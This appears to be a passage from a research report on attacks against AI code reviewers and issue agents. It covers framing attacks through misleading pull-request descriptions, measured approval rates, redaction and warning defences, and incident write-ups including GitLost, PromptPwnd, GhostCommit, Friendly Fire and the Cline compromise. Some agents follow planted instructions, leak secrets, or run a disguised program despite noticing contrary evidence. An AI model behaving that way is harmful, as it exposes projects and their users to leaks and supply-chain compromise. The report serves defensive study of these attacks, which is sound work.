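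The experiment was small, however. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them. Most of the problems concerned code quality, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and few resembled the vulnerabilities in the framing attacks.

When the review listed every planted problem, the developers usually reported them all. They still took about as long as developers who worked alone, because they had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. That would keep the human check independent, but it would require a full human review.

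Wrong advice can be hard to resist even after a warning. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to recommend MD5. The paper reports that neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame people's reliance on it. The participants were writing code, and rejecting bad advice may be easier for a reviewer, whose job is to find fault.

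The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In code review, a human reviewer can agree with an approval in one click, but to disagree they must find the flaw and explain it to a contributor who may argue back.

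None of these experiments gave code reviewers a false verdict of "safe", so they can't show how much such a verdict lowers detection. ChatGPT's silence about a flawed line is similar, but silence may reassure people less than an explicit verdict of "secure" with reasons. An experiment to test this would need to hide from reviewers which verdicts are real. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) shows that such deception is practical in a code-review study. Its participants reviewed four pull requests written entirely by people, but the researchers had labelled some passages as written by a language model. The label made reviewers spend more time on the code without increasing their scrutiny.

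### How often a person really looks

In many projects, the second look may not happen at all. According to one widely repeated figure, 73 percent of merged pull requests in 300 active projects received no substantive review from a person or a bot. Pipeline Mag's *AI Code Reviewers Can Coach Attackers to Approval* (2026), an AI-generated article, takes the figure from the news site BleepingComputer, which attributes it to researchers at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. Pipeline Mag doesn't explain what counted as substantive. If the figure is right, at least 73 percent had no substantive human review, and the share could be higher because some of the rest may have had only a bot's review.

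*Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%*, apparently a press release, reports an even lower rate of review, with 14.6 percent of GitHub pull requests formally reviewed on average, compared with 86 percent for Google's Gemini CLI and 53 percent for OpenAI's Codex. The self-merge rate in its title is harder to interpret, because an author may merge a change after a colleague has approved it.

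These averages probably exaggerate the danger from strangers. They include routine changes by a project's own developers, and many GitHub projects have only one developer, who has nobody to ask for a review. Unless a project has automated merging, someone with merge rights normally has to accept a stranger's pull request, though that person may not have read the code.

Comment records don't show how many people read a pull request. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studies "silent" pull requests from AI tools, which projects merged or closed without any comments or discussion. Some of these may have had a careful reader who found nothing to object to. A reviewer who writes "looks good" may also not have reviewed the code.

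Attention may also fade with repetition. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the share ending in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. (Most of the remaining reviews were comments without a verdict.) The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest.

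Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for this is habit under a growing workload. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. But the agents were updated during those seven months, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more of it and commented less. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most, but this is weak evidence of carelessness, because an approval usually needs fewer comments than an objection.

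Developers describe a shortage of attention for review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses practitioners' online discussions, several predict that human review will become shallow or disappear as AI tools produce more code than people can read. Another practitioner notes that the number of reviewers has not grown. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that more agent activity did not necessarily bring in more reviewers, and that pull requests handled by one person were merged about as often as those handled by several. Merge rates don't measure how many flaws reviewers caught, so this doesn't show that extra reviewers are useless.

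### Measured rates in the bad-merge formula

Each cell in the next table gives the chance of a bad merge, calculated with the bad-merge formula. The inputs are the approval rates that Mitropoulos and colleagues found for Claude Code and the human miss rates from the two experiments on planted vulnerabilities.

| Second look | Person misses | No framing, AI approves 6% | One tailored description, AI approves 47% | Refined description, AI approves 100% |
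|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, reviewer warned that a flaw exists | 19% | 1% | 9% | 19% |
| SQL injection, no warning | 35% | 2% | 16% | 35% |
| Password in log, reviewer told to check security | 54% | 3% | 25% | 54% |
| Password in log, no security instruction | 97% | 6% | 46% | 97% |
| No second look | 100% | 6% | 47% | 100% |

The table is illustrative, because the people and the AI reviewed different flaws. It also assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. If people found only one in seven of the flaws the AI missed, as Tufano and colleagues' rough estimate suggests, the chance of a bad merge after refinement would be 86 percent.

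Removing the second look multiplies bad merges by 1 divided by the person's miss rate. For a familiar flaw such as the SQL injection, bad merges almost triple. For the password in the log, they almost double if the person had been checking security, and rise by only 3 percent if not. By comparison, going from no framing to a refined description multiplies the AI's approvals by 17 in this sample, but the exact factor is uncertain because there was only one approval without framing.

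In absolute terms, a human second look matters most when the AI is easiest to persuade. Refined text misled the newer reviewer, based on Claude Sonnet 5, on 8 percent of vulnerabilities. A person who caught 65 percent of those would lower the rate to about 3 percent, a reduction of about 5 percentage points. With Claude Code in the earlier study, the same person would prevent 65 bad merges in every 100 attacks that used refined descriptions.

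So far the calculation assumes that someone inspects every change that the AI approves. If a person really inspects only a share r of them, and finds a share d of the flaws in those, then

chance that the person misses the flaw = 1 − r × d

If a person inspects 27 percent of approved changes (r), the most that the 73 percent figure would allow, the miss rate is 82 percent even for the SQL injection, which inspectors catch 65 percent of the time (d). Removing the person would then increase bad merges by only about a fifth. Inspecting every approved change would lower the miss rate to 35 percent. For the password in the log, inspecting every approved change would lower the miss rate only from 99 to 97 percent without a security instruction, but to 54 percent with one.

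A project with little time for review could therefore gain more by having a person check the security of a few sensitive changes than by having them quickly approve everything. The gain depends on choosing the right changes without relying on the contributor's description. If the AI reads that description before sorting pull requests by risk, a framing attack can both win the AI's approval and keep a harmful change from reaching the person. Sorting by which files the diff touches, such as those that handle logins or permissions, would avoid that weakness.

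## Permissions and configuration in deployed review pipelines

A project's settings determine the possible consequences of an AI reviewer's mistake. The same wrong verdict may lead to a misleading comment on a pull request in one project and a vulnerability in released code in another. Settings also influence how often the reviewer is wrong, because they control its prompt, its tools and the text it receives.

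### From a comment to a merge

Two of the projects whose pipelines Mitropoulos and colleagues reproduced give Claude Code different powers. At strapi, a system for managing website content, Claude Code only posts a comment. The dangerous pull request that it rated ten out of ten for security came from the strapi tests. A maintainer there could have read that rating, but would still have had to approve and merge the pull request.

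The xbmc workflow lets the reviewer run one command that posts comments and another that submits formal reviews. Its prompt tells the model to comment if it finds problems and to approve if everything looks good. A mistaken approval is therefore submitted as a formal review, but a correct objection is posted only as a comment, which doesn't block a merge by itself. If the project's merge rules require one approval and accept the AI's, a maintainer can merge the change without anyone having read the code.

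Automatic merging removes the maintainer's decision too. Mitropoulos and colleagues consider this the worst case, especially for projects that much other software depends on. On GitHub, someone with write access can switch on auto-merge for a pull request, which then merges as soon as it meets the project's requirements. They can do this before the review begins, so their involvement doesn't show that a person also checked the change.

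| Reviewer's power | Result of a wrong "safe" verdict | Remaining human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Comments only (strapi) | A reassuring comment | Whether to approve and merge |
| Approves if it finds nothing (xbmc) | A formal approval | Whether to merge, plus any further approval the rules require |
| Approves, with automatic merging | The vulnerability enters the code | None, unless the rules also require a person's approval |

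Some projects require two approvals, and an AI may replace one of the two human reviewers. Suppose each person misses 35 percent of harmful changes, the rate for the SQL injection in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. If their errors are independent, both would miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12 percent. Replacing one person with an AI that approves 8 percent of harmful changes lowers this to about 3 percent. If the AI approves all of them, as Claude Code eventually did with refined descriptions, it rises to 35 percent. The swap makes the project safer only if the AI approves fewer harmful changes than the person would have missed, which depends on the attack as well as the model.

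### Letting Copilot's approval count

Copilot has been able to fill one of those places since 1 September 2026. GitHub released the feature as a public preview, off by default. Enterprise administrators can keep it off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can enable it for all or some of its projects, or leave the choice to each project's administrators.

If someone adds commits after Copilot has approved a pull request, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's. An attacker therefore can't get a harmless version approved and then add the harmful part under the same approval. The rule does little against refinement, though, in which the attacker revises a rejected change and tries again.

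Administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A project could accept its approval for translations and documentation but require a person to approve changes to the login code. A contributor can't get around this restriction with a misleading description, because the restriction depends on which files the diff changes. It fails if the harmful code is in a path that looks harmless, like the part of the XZ Utils backdoor hidden among test files.

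Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, even in projects where Copilot isn't allowed to approve pull requests. The assessment doesn't count towards the merge requirements, but it could still reassure a hurried maintainer, and it gives an attacker a clear verdict to aim for.

GitHub has made several other changes that reduce the need for a person to start a review. In a changelog post on 2 October, *Copilot code review* (2026), GitHub announced that scripts can request reviews and choose how thorough each one should be. This helps projects that build their own pipelines, but an attacker with a Copilot subscription could use it to automate rehearsing attacks on a private copy. GitHub (2026) announced in August that automatic reviews can also cover pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. If a project's approval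 settings extend to those pull requests, one AI could write a change and another approve it.

Defaults matter because many teams never change them. From 20 July 2026, turning on GitHub Code Quality, a separate product, also created a rule that requested a Copilot review of every pull request to the project's main branch. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their own choice, and in early August GitHub (2026) reversed the change and turned off the settings it had enabled. For those 18 days, a team could get an autonomous reviewer without deciding to use one, although the reviewer's verdict did not yet count as an approval.

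Administrators can now also change review settings by script, from an enterprise-wide policy down to a single project, according to GitHub's post *Copilot code review* (6 November 2026). One script could tighten the rules in hundreds of projects at once, or loosen them by mistake.

### How many projects grant these powers

The published counts measure the use of AI reviewers, not their permissions. Mitropoulos and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the company PullFlow, in which 14 percent of 40.3 million pull requests involved AI review. Their own search can't provide a rate for permissions either, because they looked only for projects that ran Claude Code on pull requests, had more than ten successful runs and had at least one publicly recorded vulnerability, and they stopped once they had ten.

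Researchers could survey permissions because open-source projects publish their workflow files. They would have to record what starts the review, which commands the AI reviewer may run, and whether strangers can trigger the review. They would also need the merge rules, because a workflow file does not show whether the reviewer's approval counts toward merging.

The xbmc workflow starts on pull_request_target, an event that runs a workflow with the target project's own permissions and secrets even when the pull request comes from a stranger's copy of the project. GitHub's ordinary pull request event normally withholds secrets and write access from such pull requests. But Anthropic's tool ignores people without write access by default, so a project can use pull_request_target and still not review strangers' changes.

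Mitropoulos and colleagues suggest removing AI security review for untrusted contributors and relying more on people, since a mistaken approval creates false confidence. This is sensible where the AI's approval counts towards a merge. The case is weaker where the AI only comments, because it catches some of the many flaws that human reviewers miss on their own. For pull requests from untrusted contributors, a project could keep the AI's objections and suppress its approvals, which would preserve most of the benefit without the false confidence.

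### Settings that affect the reviewer's judgement

Tools differ in how much of the contributor's text they pass to the model. Shahriar and colleagues note that PR-Agent, an open-source reviewer, puts the title, branch name and description in the same message as the diff. CodeRabbit also uses comment text and the results of other scanners. Some tools include the author's name, which a contributor may be able to forge. Shahriar and colleagues cite research in which 95.4 percent of users did not sign their commits, so a project often has no cryptographic proof of who wrote a change.

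The xbmc prompt lists security vulnerabilities among the things to check. No study has run a deployed pipeline with and without such a line, but the wording experiments suggest that it matters. When Shahriar and colleagues asked models to identify violations of secure coding guidelines, detection rose by 11 points for flaws that require reasoning about the program's behaviour, but by only 4 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, about 91 percent of which the models already caught. False alarms also rose, so a project that adds a security instruction is likely to see more objections to honest changes.

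A reviewer's tools determine whether it can check a contributor's claims. Copilot can consult issue trackers and documentation through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. GitHub (2026) restricts the reviewer's MCP calls to reading, so a misled reviewer can't use them to change anything in those systems. It can still read misleading text there, such as an issue that the attacker opened to support the claims in the pull request. Connections that a team set up for Copilot's coding agent also apply to reviews automatically, so the reviewer may consult sources that nobody chose with security in mind.

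Another setting controls how much effort goes into each review. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), a post from 17 November, introduced an adaptive mode that reviews routine changes quickly. If a tool relies partly on a change's description to decide whether it is routine, describing a harmful change as tidying up could make the review shallower as well as less critical.

More detailed or more frequent feedback helps honest contributors and attackers alike. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, attackers who received full explanations succeeded more often than those who saw only the verdict. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) describes a rule that can rerun the review whenever someone pushes new commits, and can review drafts before the author marks them ready. Honest developers can use this to fix mistakes early, but an attacker can also use it to collect several verdicts before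 a maintainer has any reason to look.

Finally, a public configuration lets an attacker rehearse more accurately. To reproduce each Claude Code pipeline, Mitropoulos and colleagues took the project's prompt and model setting, replaced the live pull request with the latest commit and a text file containing the description, and ran the review in a container. Since June, GitHub (2026) has let Copilot's reviewer use AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI agents. Anyone can read that file in a public project, so an attacker can include it when rehearsing against Copilot on a private copy.

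Keeping the configuration private would make rehearsal less reliable, but it wouldn't stop attacks that need no rehearsal. Shahriar and colleagues simulated an attacker that did not know the model or its prompt and never saw a verdict, and it still reversed many correct detections.

### Reviewing the code without its description

Redaction keeps a misleading description from reaching the reviewer. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, the revised version of their study, Mitropoulos and colleagues removed different parts of the metadata from the refined pull requests. The table shows how many harmful changes each reviewer still accepted, counting unclear verdicts as acceptances.

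| Metadata removed | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description and code comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| All three | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

CodeRabbit's apparent improvement in the second row may be due to chance. In repeat reviews with all the text in place, it approved the refined pull requests only 66 percent of the time. At that rate, a rerun would have let through about 10 of the 16, roughly as many as passed without the description. For Claude Code, a rerun would have let through about 13 of 17, so the drop to 5 probably reflects a real effect. The unclear verdicts make both comparisons approximate.

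The attacker had also made the same arguments elsewhere. In the first version of the study, Claude Code accepted a change to mlflow, a machine-learning tool, after the researchers had removed the change's description. Claude Code wrote in its review that "the added comment appropriately explains this non-obvious security mechanism". If a project redacts only the description, a contributor can still make the same case in two other places.

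CodeRabbit accepted twelve changes without a description but rejected them once the commit message and comments were also removed. For ten of them, removing either the commit message or the comments was enough to make it reject the change, which suggests that the two texts were effective only in combination. Of the other two changes, CodeRabbit accepted one with only the comments and the other with only the commit message.

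After full redaction, the reviewers still accepted four changes, the same four they had accepted without any framing. They accepted one because its flaw affects only an unusual configuration, and the other three because of the bug in CodeRabbit's pipeline. Text had not caused these mistakes, so removing more of it would not have helped.

Redaction also has drawbacks, which the experiment could not measure because it contained no harmless pull requests. In the invoice example, an honest developer might delete the ownership check after moving it to another file. A reviewer that can search the project may find the moved check, but one that sees only the diff would have to guess, and would probably object. Some reasons for a change, such as a decision to stop supporting an old product, don't appear in the code.

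A description can help expose an attack, as when Claude Code and GPT-5.5 rejected harmful changes whose descriptions didn't match the code. Removing the description takes that evidence away from the reviewer.

A project should remove only the text that arrives with the pull request and keep its own history and existing comments, which the attacker did not write. In the first version of the study, Claude Code kept rejecting a change to shakapacker, a tool for web developers, despite repeated reframing. Mitropoulos and colleagues think this was probably because the message on the original fix began with "CRITICAL SECURITY FIX". Some persuasive text would still remain in the code itself, since an attacker can give a dangerous function a reassuring name. Mitropoulos and colleagues mention replacing such names with neutral ones, but this would also make honest code harder to understand.

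Reviewing each change twice might avoid most of these drawbacks. The AI would judge the code first without the contributor's description and then with it. A person would examine any change that passed only the second time, since that approval would depend on the contributor's word. Nobody has tested this arrangement on framed pull requests, and its usefulness would depend on how many honest changes it sent to people.

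### Telling the reviewer to ignore the description

Telling the reviewer to ignore the metadata is easier than redacting it, but less reliable. In the first version of their study, Mitropoulos and colleagues asked Copilot's chat assistant to review 34 framed pull requests. It recommended accepting 6 and gave unclear advice on another 6. The researchers then opened a new chat for each of these 12 and told Copilot to ignore the title, description and commit messages. It rejected all 12.

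That result probably overstates the value of the instruction. Copilot had already expressed doubts about six of the 12 changes, so even a weak instruction could have led it to reject them. The researchers also didn't repeat the original question as a control, and Copilot might have rejected some of the changes on a second attempt without the instruction.

Adding a similar instruction for Claude Code after removing the description restored four of the five rejections that redaction alone had not. Some reviews still referred to the text that the model was supposed to ignore.

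Shahriar and colleagues got much worse results in their simulated scanner. They tested a general instruction to ignore metadata and a detailed one that named the kinds of text involved and warned that the person submitting the code might have written that text. The table shows how often the combined attack turned a correct detection into a "safe" verdict.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Detailed warning |
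|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |

The detailed warning helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 a lot, but the attack still succeeded at least 39 percent of the time against every open model. Claude did worse with either warning. The researchers did not test the warnings without an attack, so they can't tell whether the warnings made Claude easier to persuade or just less willing to flag code.

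The code may explain part of the contrast with Copilot. The pull requests Copilot reviewed undid earlier repairs, so the diff often showed a protection being removed, and a reviewer that ignored the description could still see the deletion. In the simulated scanner, the vulnerable function appeared as new code, so there was no deleted check to notice. An instruction to ignore the metadata can't help a model that struggles to find the flaw from the code alone.

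Warnings about code comments had similarly mixed results in the experiments by Thornton and by Wu and Nita-Rotaru. If a project can do without the contributor's text, deleting it before the review is safer than telling the model to ignore it, because the model may not follow the instruction.

### What a stricter review costs

Redaction can't stop an attacker who changes the code, so Gong and colleagues tried other defences on the 33 code revisions that had fooled Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the total cost of the reviews and an estimated cost per review, based on how many attacks remained in each round.

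| Reviewer | Attacks stopped | Total cost | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0 of 33 | $12 | $0.16 |
| Adds a static analyser | 20 of 33 | $50 | $0.43 |
| Checks the root cause | 23 of 33 | $52 | $0.41 |
| Rechecks the whole diff each round | 22 of 33 | $53 | $0.41 |
| Runs a supplied exploit | 29 of 33 | $73 | $0.49 |
| Uses Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 of 33 | $96 | $0.81 |

The root-cause check cost more than four times as much as the ordinary review in total, but only about two and a half times as much per review. The ordinary reviewer approved most of the attacks early and carried out about 77 reviews, while the root-cause reviewer kept rejecting them and carried out about 128. For a project that receives mostly honest pull requests, the increase in total cost would be closer to the per-review increase. Chance probably accounts for some of the attacks stopped.

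The defences missed different attacks, and each of the 33 attacks failed against at least one defence. The four defences that need no ready-made exploit together stopped 30. Running all four would have cost $251, about 21 times as much as the ordinary review. All of the defences still approved the genuine repairs, but that is weak evidence of how they would treat ordinary changes, which may not be security fixes.

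More checking didn't help when the reviewer checked the wrong thing. In msgpackr, a JavaScript package for encoding and decoding data, the root-cause reviewer tested whether an attacker could tamper with the program's built-in objects. The flaw was a function that could call itself without limit, and the approved code still crashed. In url-parse, which interprets web addresses, the reviewer was given an exploit but still accepted a protection that covered only HTTP addresses, although it had noticed the same problem with other types. Fable 5.1 was the only defence that stopped this attack.

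Gong and colleagues recommend starting with the ordinary review and switching to a stricter one when a security risk appears. This keeps costs down, but it relies on the ordinary reviewer to notice the risk. That reviewer approved 10 of the 33 attacks in the first round, so a project that waited for it to object would never have given those changes the stricter review.

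## What incident reports show

Incident reports describe what happened when unattended agents read text or code from strangers, either in working pipelines or in copies of them. Only some of these agents reviewed code. Others sorted issues, the public messages in which users report bugs or ask for features. But all of them could act on a stranger's text without waiting for a person.

### Agents that followed planted instructions

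In July 2026, the security company Noma showed that an agent could publish part of a private project after reading a public issue. In *GitLost*, Levi tested GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets a team describe an agent's task in plain language and choose the event that starts it. The agent could read other projects in the organisation, including private ones, and post public comments. The issue looked like a sales executive's request after a customer meeting, and it included a planted request for files. An automated step assigned the issue, which started the agent, and the agent posted a private project's introductory file in a public comment that no person had approved. The researchers ran this demonstration on their own projects.

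GitHub had safeguards against such leaks, and Levi got past them by repeatedly varying the wording. The sales story may have helped, but Levi doesn't report a test without it, so it's unclear from this case whether framing contributed. The agent's permissions clearly contributed, because without access to private projects it would have had nothing secret to post, however badly the issue misled it. An agent that answers public issues has no obvious need for that access.

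The security company Aikido had found a similar weakness in December 2025. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes an agent that sorted issues for Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. The agent had credentials for a Google Cloud account and the project on GitHub, and could edit issues without anyone's approval. Aikido made a private copy of the set-up with test credentials, and the agent published them in the text of an issue that contained a planted instruction. Google fixed the real workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

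Daelman calls this the first confirmed real-world demonstration of its kind. The vulnerable configuration was real, but the theft took place only in the copy. Aikido says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same pattern in their workflows. It acknowledges that it confirmed a way to exploit only some of the workflows it found. Some responded only to a project's existing collaborators, so outsiders could not trigger them.

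GhostCommit, another demonstration from July 2026, hid written instructions in an image in a pull request, where a human reviewer was unlikely to look. The cloud security company Aviatrix attributes it to a research group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the project's policy files referred to the image, while the visible changes looked ordinary. An agent that read the image could take passwords and keys from the project's settings file and write them into the code as harmless-looking data. A person might well have reviewed such a pull request, but would not have found the instructions by reading the code alone.

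The software around the model affected the outcome. Rankiteo's *CodeRabbit and GitHub*, a summary of a news report, says that Claude Opus, running in the coding tool Antigravity, wrote the secret into the code, then recognised the attack and deleted the secret. It says the same model had the opposite outcome in other software. The researchers also built a defence that examines images in pull requests. It blocked 79 of 80 attack variants and raised no false alarms on 30 legitimate pull requests.

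### A disguised program in a security review

Friendly Fire comes closer to a framing attack. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the rapid deployment of AI, published the demonstration in July 2026. Its researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. The altered documentation recommended a routine security check, which started a disguised program. When the researchers asked a coding agent to perform security testing on the library, it ran the program as part of its review.

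The agents were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and both could run commands on the user's computer. The researchers used each tool's automatic mode, in which the user has to approve only the commands that a classifier does not mark as safe. A person started the review, but nobody approved the harmful command. The attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Hacker News found no reports of anyone using it outside the laboratory.

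AI Now classes the attack as prompt injection, and the documentation did recommend an action, which was to run the project's own security check. But that would have been reasonable if the description of the check had been true, so the deception depended mostly on a false reason, as in a framing attack. In an earlier case, the maintainer of another library planted a blunt order to delete code. Claude Code detected and stopped that attempt, but some other agents did not. This difference fits the expectation that a defence against planted orders will not stop false reasons, though the two cases also differed in the harm involved and how the attacker hid it.

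In some runs, the newer models noticed a problem but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program did not match the source code it supposedly came from. Liu and Gao had found that a model often fails to check a false assurance it could refute. Here the models acted on the assurance despite finding evidence against it, so telling an agent to verify claims may not be enough unless a failed check also stops the run.

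AI Now repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate. It doubts that human approval would help much, because people tend to trust automated systems and grow tired of approving requests, but did not test this. In its attack, someone approving each command would have seen a request to run what looked like the project's own security check. In GitLost, someone approving the comment would have seen that it was about to make a private file public. A human approval step probably helps more when the harm is visible in what the person has to approve.

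### The Cline release

A real attack compromised Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to respond to new issues. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan found that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands and edit files. In tests on a copy of the project, the agent followed a planted instruction every time.

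The agent did not have the keys for publishing Cline, but it could tamper with stored files that a nightly release process later reused. The keys for that process could also publish the main product, so an attacker could get from an issue to a published release without anyone approving a step.

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory, says the release added a step that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline found no other change to the tool and withdrew the release after eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that StepSecurity, a security company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads by then.

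Someone certainly stole the key, but how they got it is uncertain. The nightly release process had suspicious failures between 31 January and 3 February, and adnanthekhan considers the issue agent the most obvious route but cannot confirm it.

People also missed several chances to prevent the release. The researcher reported the weakness on 1 January and followed up repeatedly, but Cline didn't remove the agent until 9 February, after the researcher had published the details. Cline then deleted the wrong key, and two days later it told the researcher that all the old keys were invalid. Cline normally required a maintainer to approve production releases, but anyone with the key could publish without that approval.

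### Agents that refused

Two agents resisted real attacks in February 2026. A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, was searching public projects for weak pipelines and attacking them. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes the account's attack on an autonomous reviewer at the ambient-code project. The reviewer ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, and anyone could trigger it.

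An attacker's pull request replaced the project instructions file that the AI reviewer loaded as trusted material. The new version contained instructions to alter a file and post a false approval. The reviewer refused and warned the maintainers about the attack. A second pull request presented similar instructions as ordinary project policy, and the reviewer refused again. Its tools allowed it only to read and comment, so if it had obeyed, it could have posted the false approval but not changed the code.

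The same account attacked the software company Datadog. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that two issues contained planted instructions for an agent that assigned issues to teams. No person screened the issues before the agent read them. The agent recognised both attempts and continued its work. Datadog had also limited the agent's access, so a successful attack could not have reached sensitive secrets or added code to the project.

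The attacks and configurations differed from those at Cline, so the outcomes don't establish that these models were harder to mislead. Cline's workflow put the issue title straight into the prompt. Datadog's prompt contained defensive instructions, and Hamsen and colleagues recommend saving a stranger's text in a file for the agent to read. Keeping the text out of the prompt does not guarantee safety, because Daelman found that Claude could leak a project's access key even when it had fetched the planted text itself.

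Four refusals are also too few to establish that an agent is safe. If each attack had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all four would fail about 6 percent of the time. An attacker could make many more attempts. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates that an attacker making 100 injection attempts would have a 21.7 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7 percent chance against Sonnet 4.5.

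Datadog's staff did intervene in another part of the attack, which used a workflow with no model. The workflow inserted the names of changed files directly into a command, so an attacker could use a pull request to run code. The first such command ran 17 seconds after the pull request opened, but it failed. Datadog's AI reviewer, BewAIre, raised an alarm 16 seconds later. After 18 minutes, the attacker opened a second pull request, and its code added a harmless commit on a separate branch.

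The staff found the weakness and fixed it the same day. The code had already run, but the workflow could not approve or merge pull requests, and Datadog's rules prevented it from changing the main branch.

### Attacks that needed no model

Unsafe workflows also caused the most serious damage in that campaign. The attacker stole an access key from Trivy, a widely used security scanner, by getting its pipeline to run code from a pull request. Someone then used the key to make the project private and delete years of releases. None of this required an AI reviewer's approval. An alert on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts a public security mailing list, listed the weaknesses the campaign exploited. These included workflows that ran strangers' code and workflows that did not check who had triggered them.

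The campaign that the security company Radware reported in October 2026 worked in a similar way. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, says that someone used 74 GitHub accounts, many of them probably stolen, to post at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to 61 projects within about 45 minutes on 1 September. Each contained a hidden command that would run only if the project's workflow inserted the text directly into its own commands.

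No person reviewed the post before the workflow processed it, and no model decided whether to act on the text, so a model that was impossible to mislead would have made no difference. Radware found evidence that the command had run in two cases, but could not establish whether the attacker had gained the ability to change code in either.

The weakness is common. Datadog Security Labs' *Case for GitHub Actions security* reports that 38 percent of organisations had at least one workflow that was vulnerable to injected commands or had a dangerous trigger. A much larger campaign followed in November, when attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 projects and affected at least 1,835 of them, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*.

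### The cases by cause

The table sorts the cases by four causes. False framing differs from planted instructions in the same way that framing attacks differ from prompt injection. Permission is excessive when the agent or workflow can do more than is safe for its task. A workflow is unsafe when an ordinary step runs a stranger's text or code, or relies on files that a stranger could have altered.

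| Case | False framing | Planted instruction | Excessive permission | Unsafe workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLost (demonstration) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI (demonstration) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GhostCommit (demonstration) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Friendly Fire (demonstration) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Cline release (real) | Unknown | Presumed | Yes | Yes |
| ambient-code reviewer (real, refused) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
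| Datadog issue agent (real, refused) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Trivy (real) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radware campaign (real) | No | No | Unknown | Yes |

Every demonstration that misled a model also relied on the agent having excessive permissions. This is partly because researchers look for dramatic consequences, and an agent that can only post comments can cause few. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in each demonstration, but would not have made the model harder to mislead.

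None of these reports confirms a real attack that misled an AI reviewer by framing alone. Friendly Fire is the closest demonstration, but its harm came from running a program rather than from approving a bad change. The closest real attack is a campaign that began in March 2026. According to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security, one attacker used six accounts to open more than 500 malicious pull requests, all with the same title describing a routine update to the build configuration. There is no evidence that this misleading title changed an AI reviewer's verdict, and it resembles the fixed templates that had almost no effect on Claude Code and CodeRabbit in the experiments.

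The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one would be hard to recognise. A false reason for deleting a security check looks like an honest mistake, and the resulting vulnerability looks like any other bug, whereas a planted instruction is suspicious once somebody finds it. Investigators would need the reviewer's explanation to learn that the description had persuaded it, and they would need some evidence of the contributor's intentions before they could call it an attack. The XZ Utils backdoor was easier to classify as an attack because it contained deliberately hidden code.

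### Why the reports give no success rate

The number of reported incidents depends on more than how easily agents are misled:

reported successes = attacks × success rate × share of successes that someone reports

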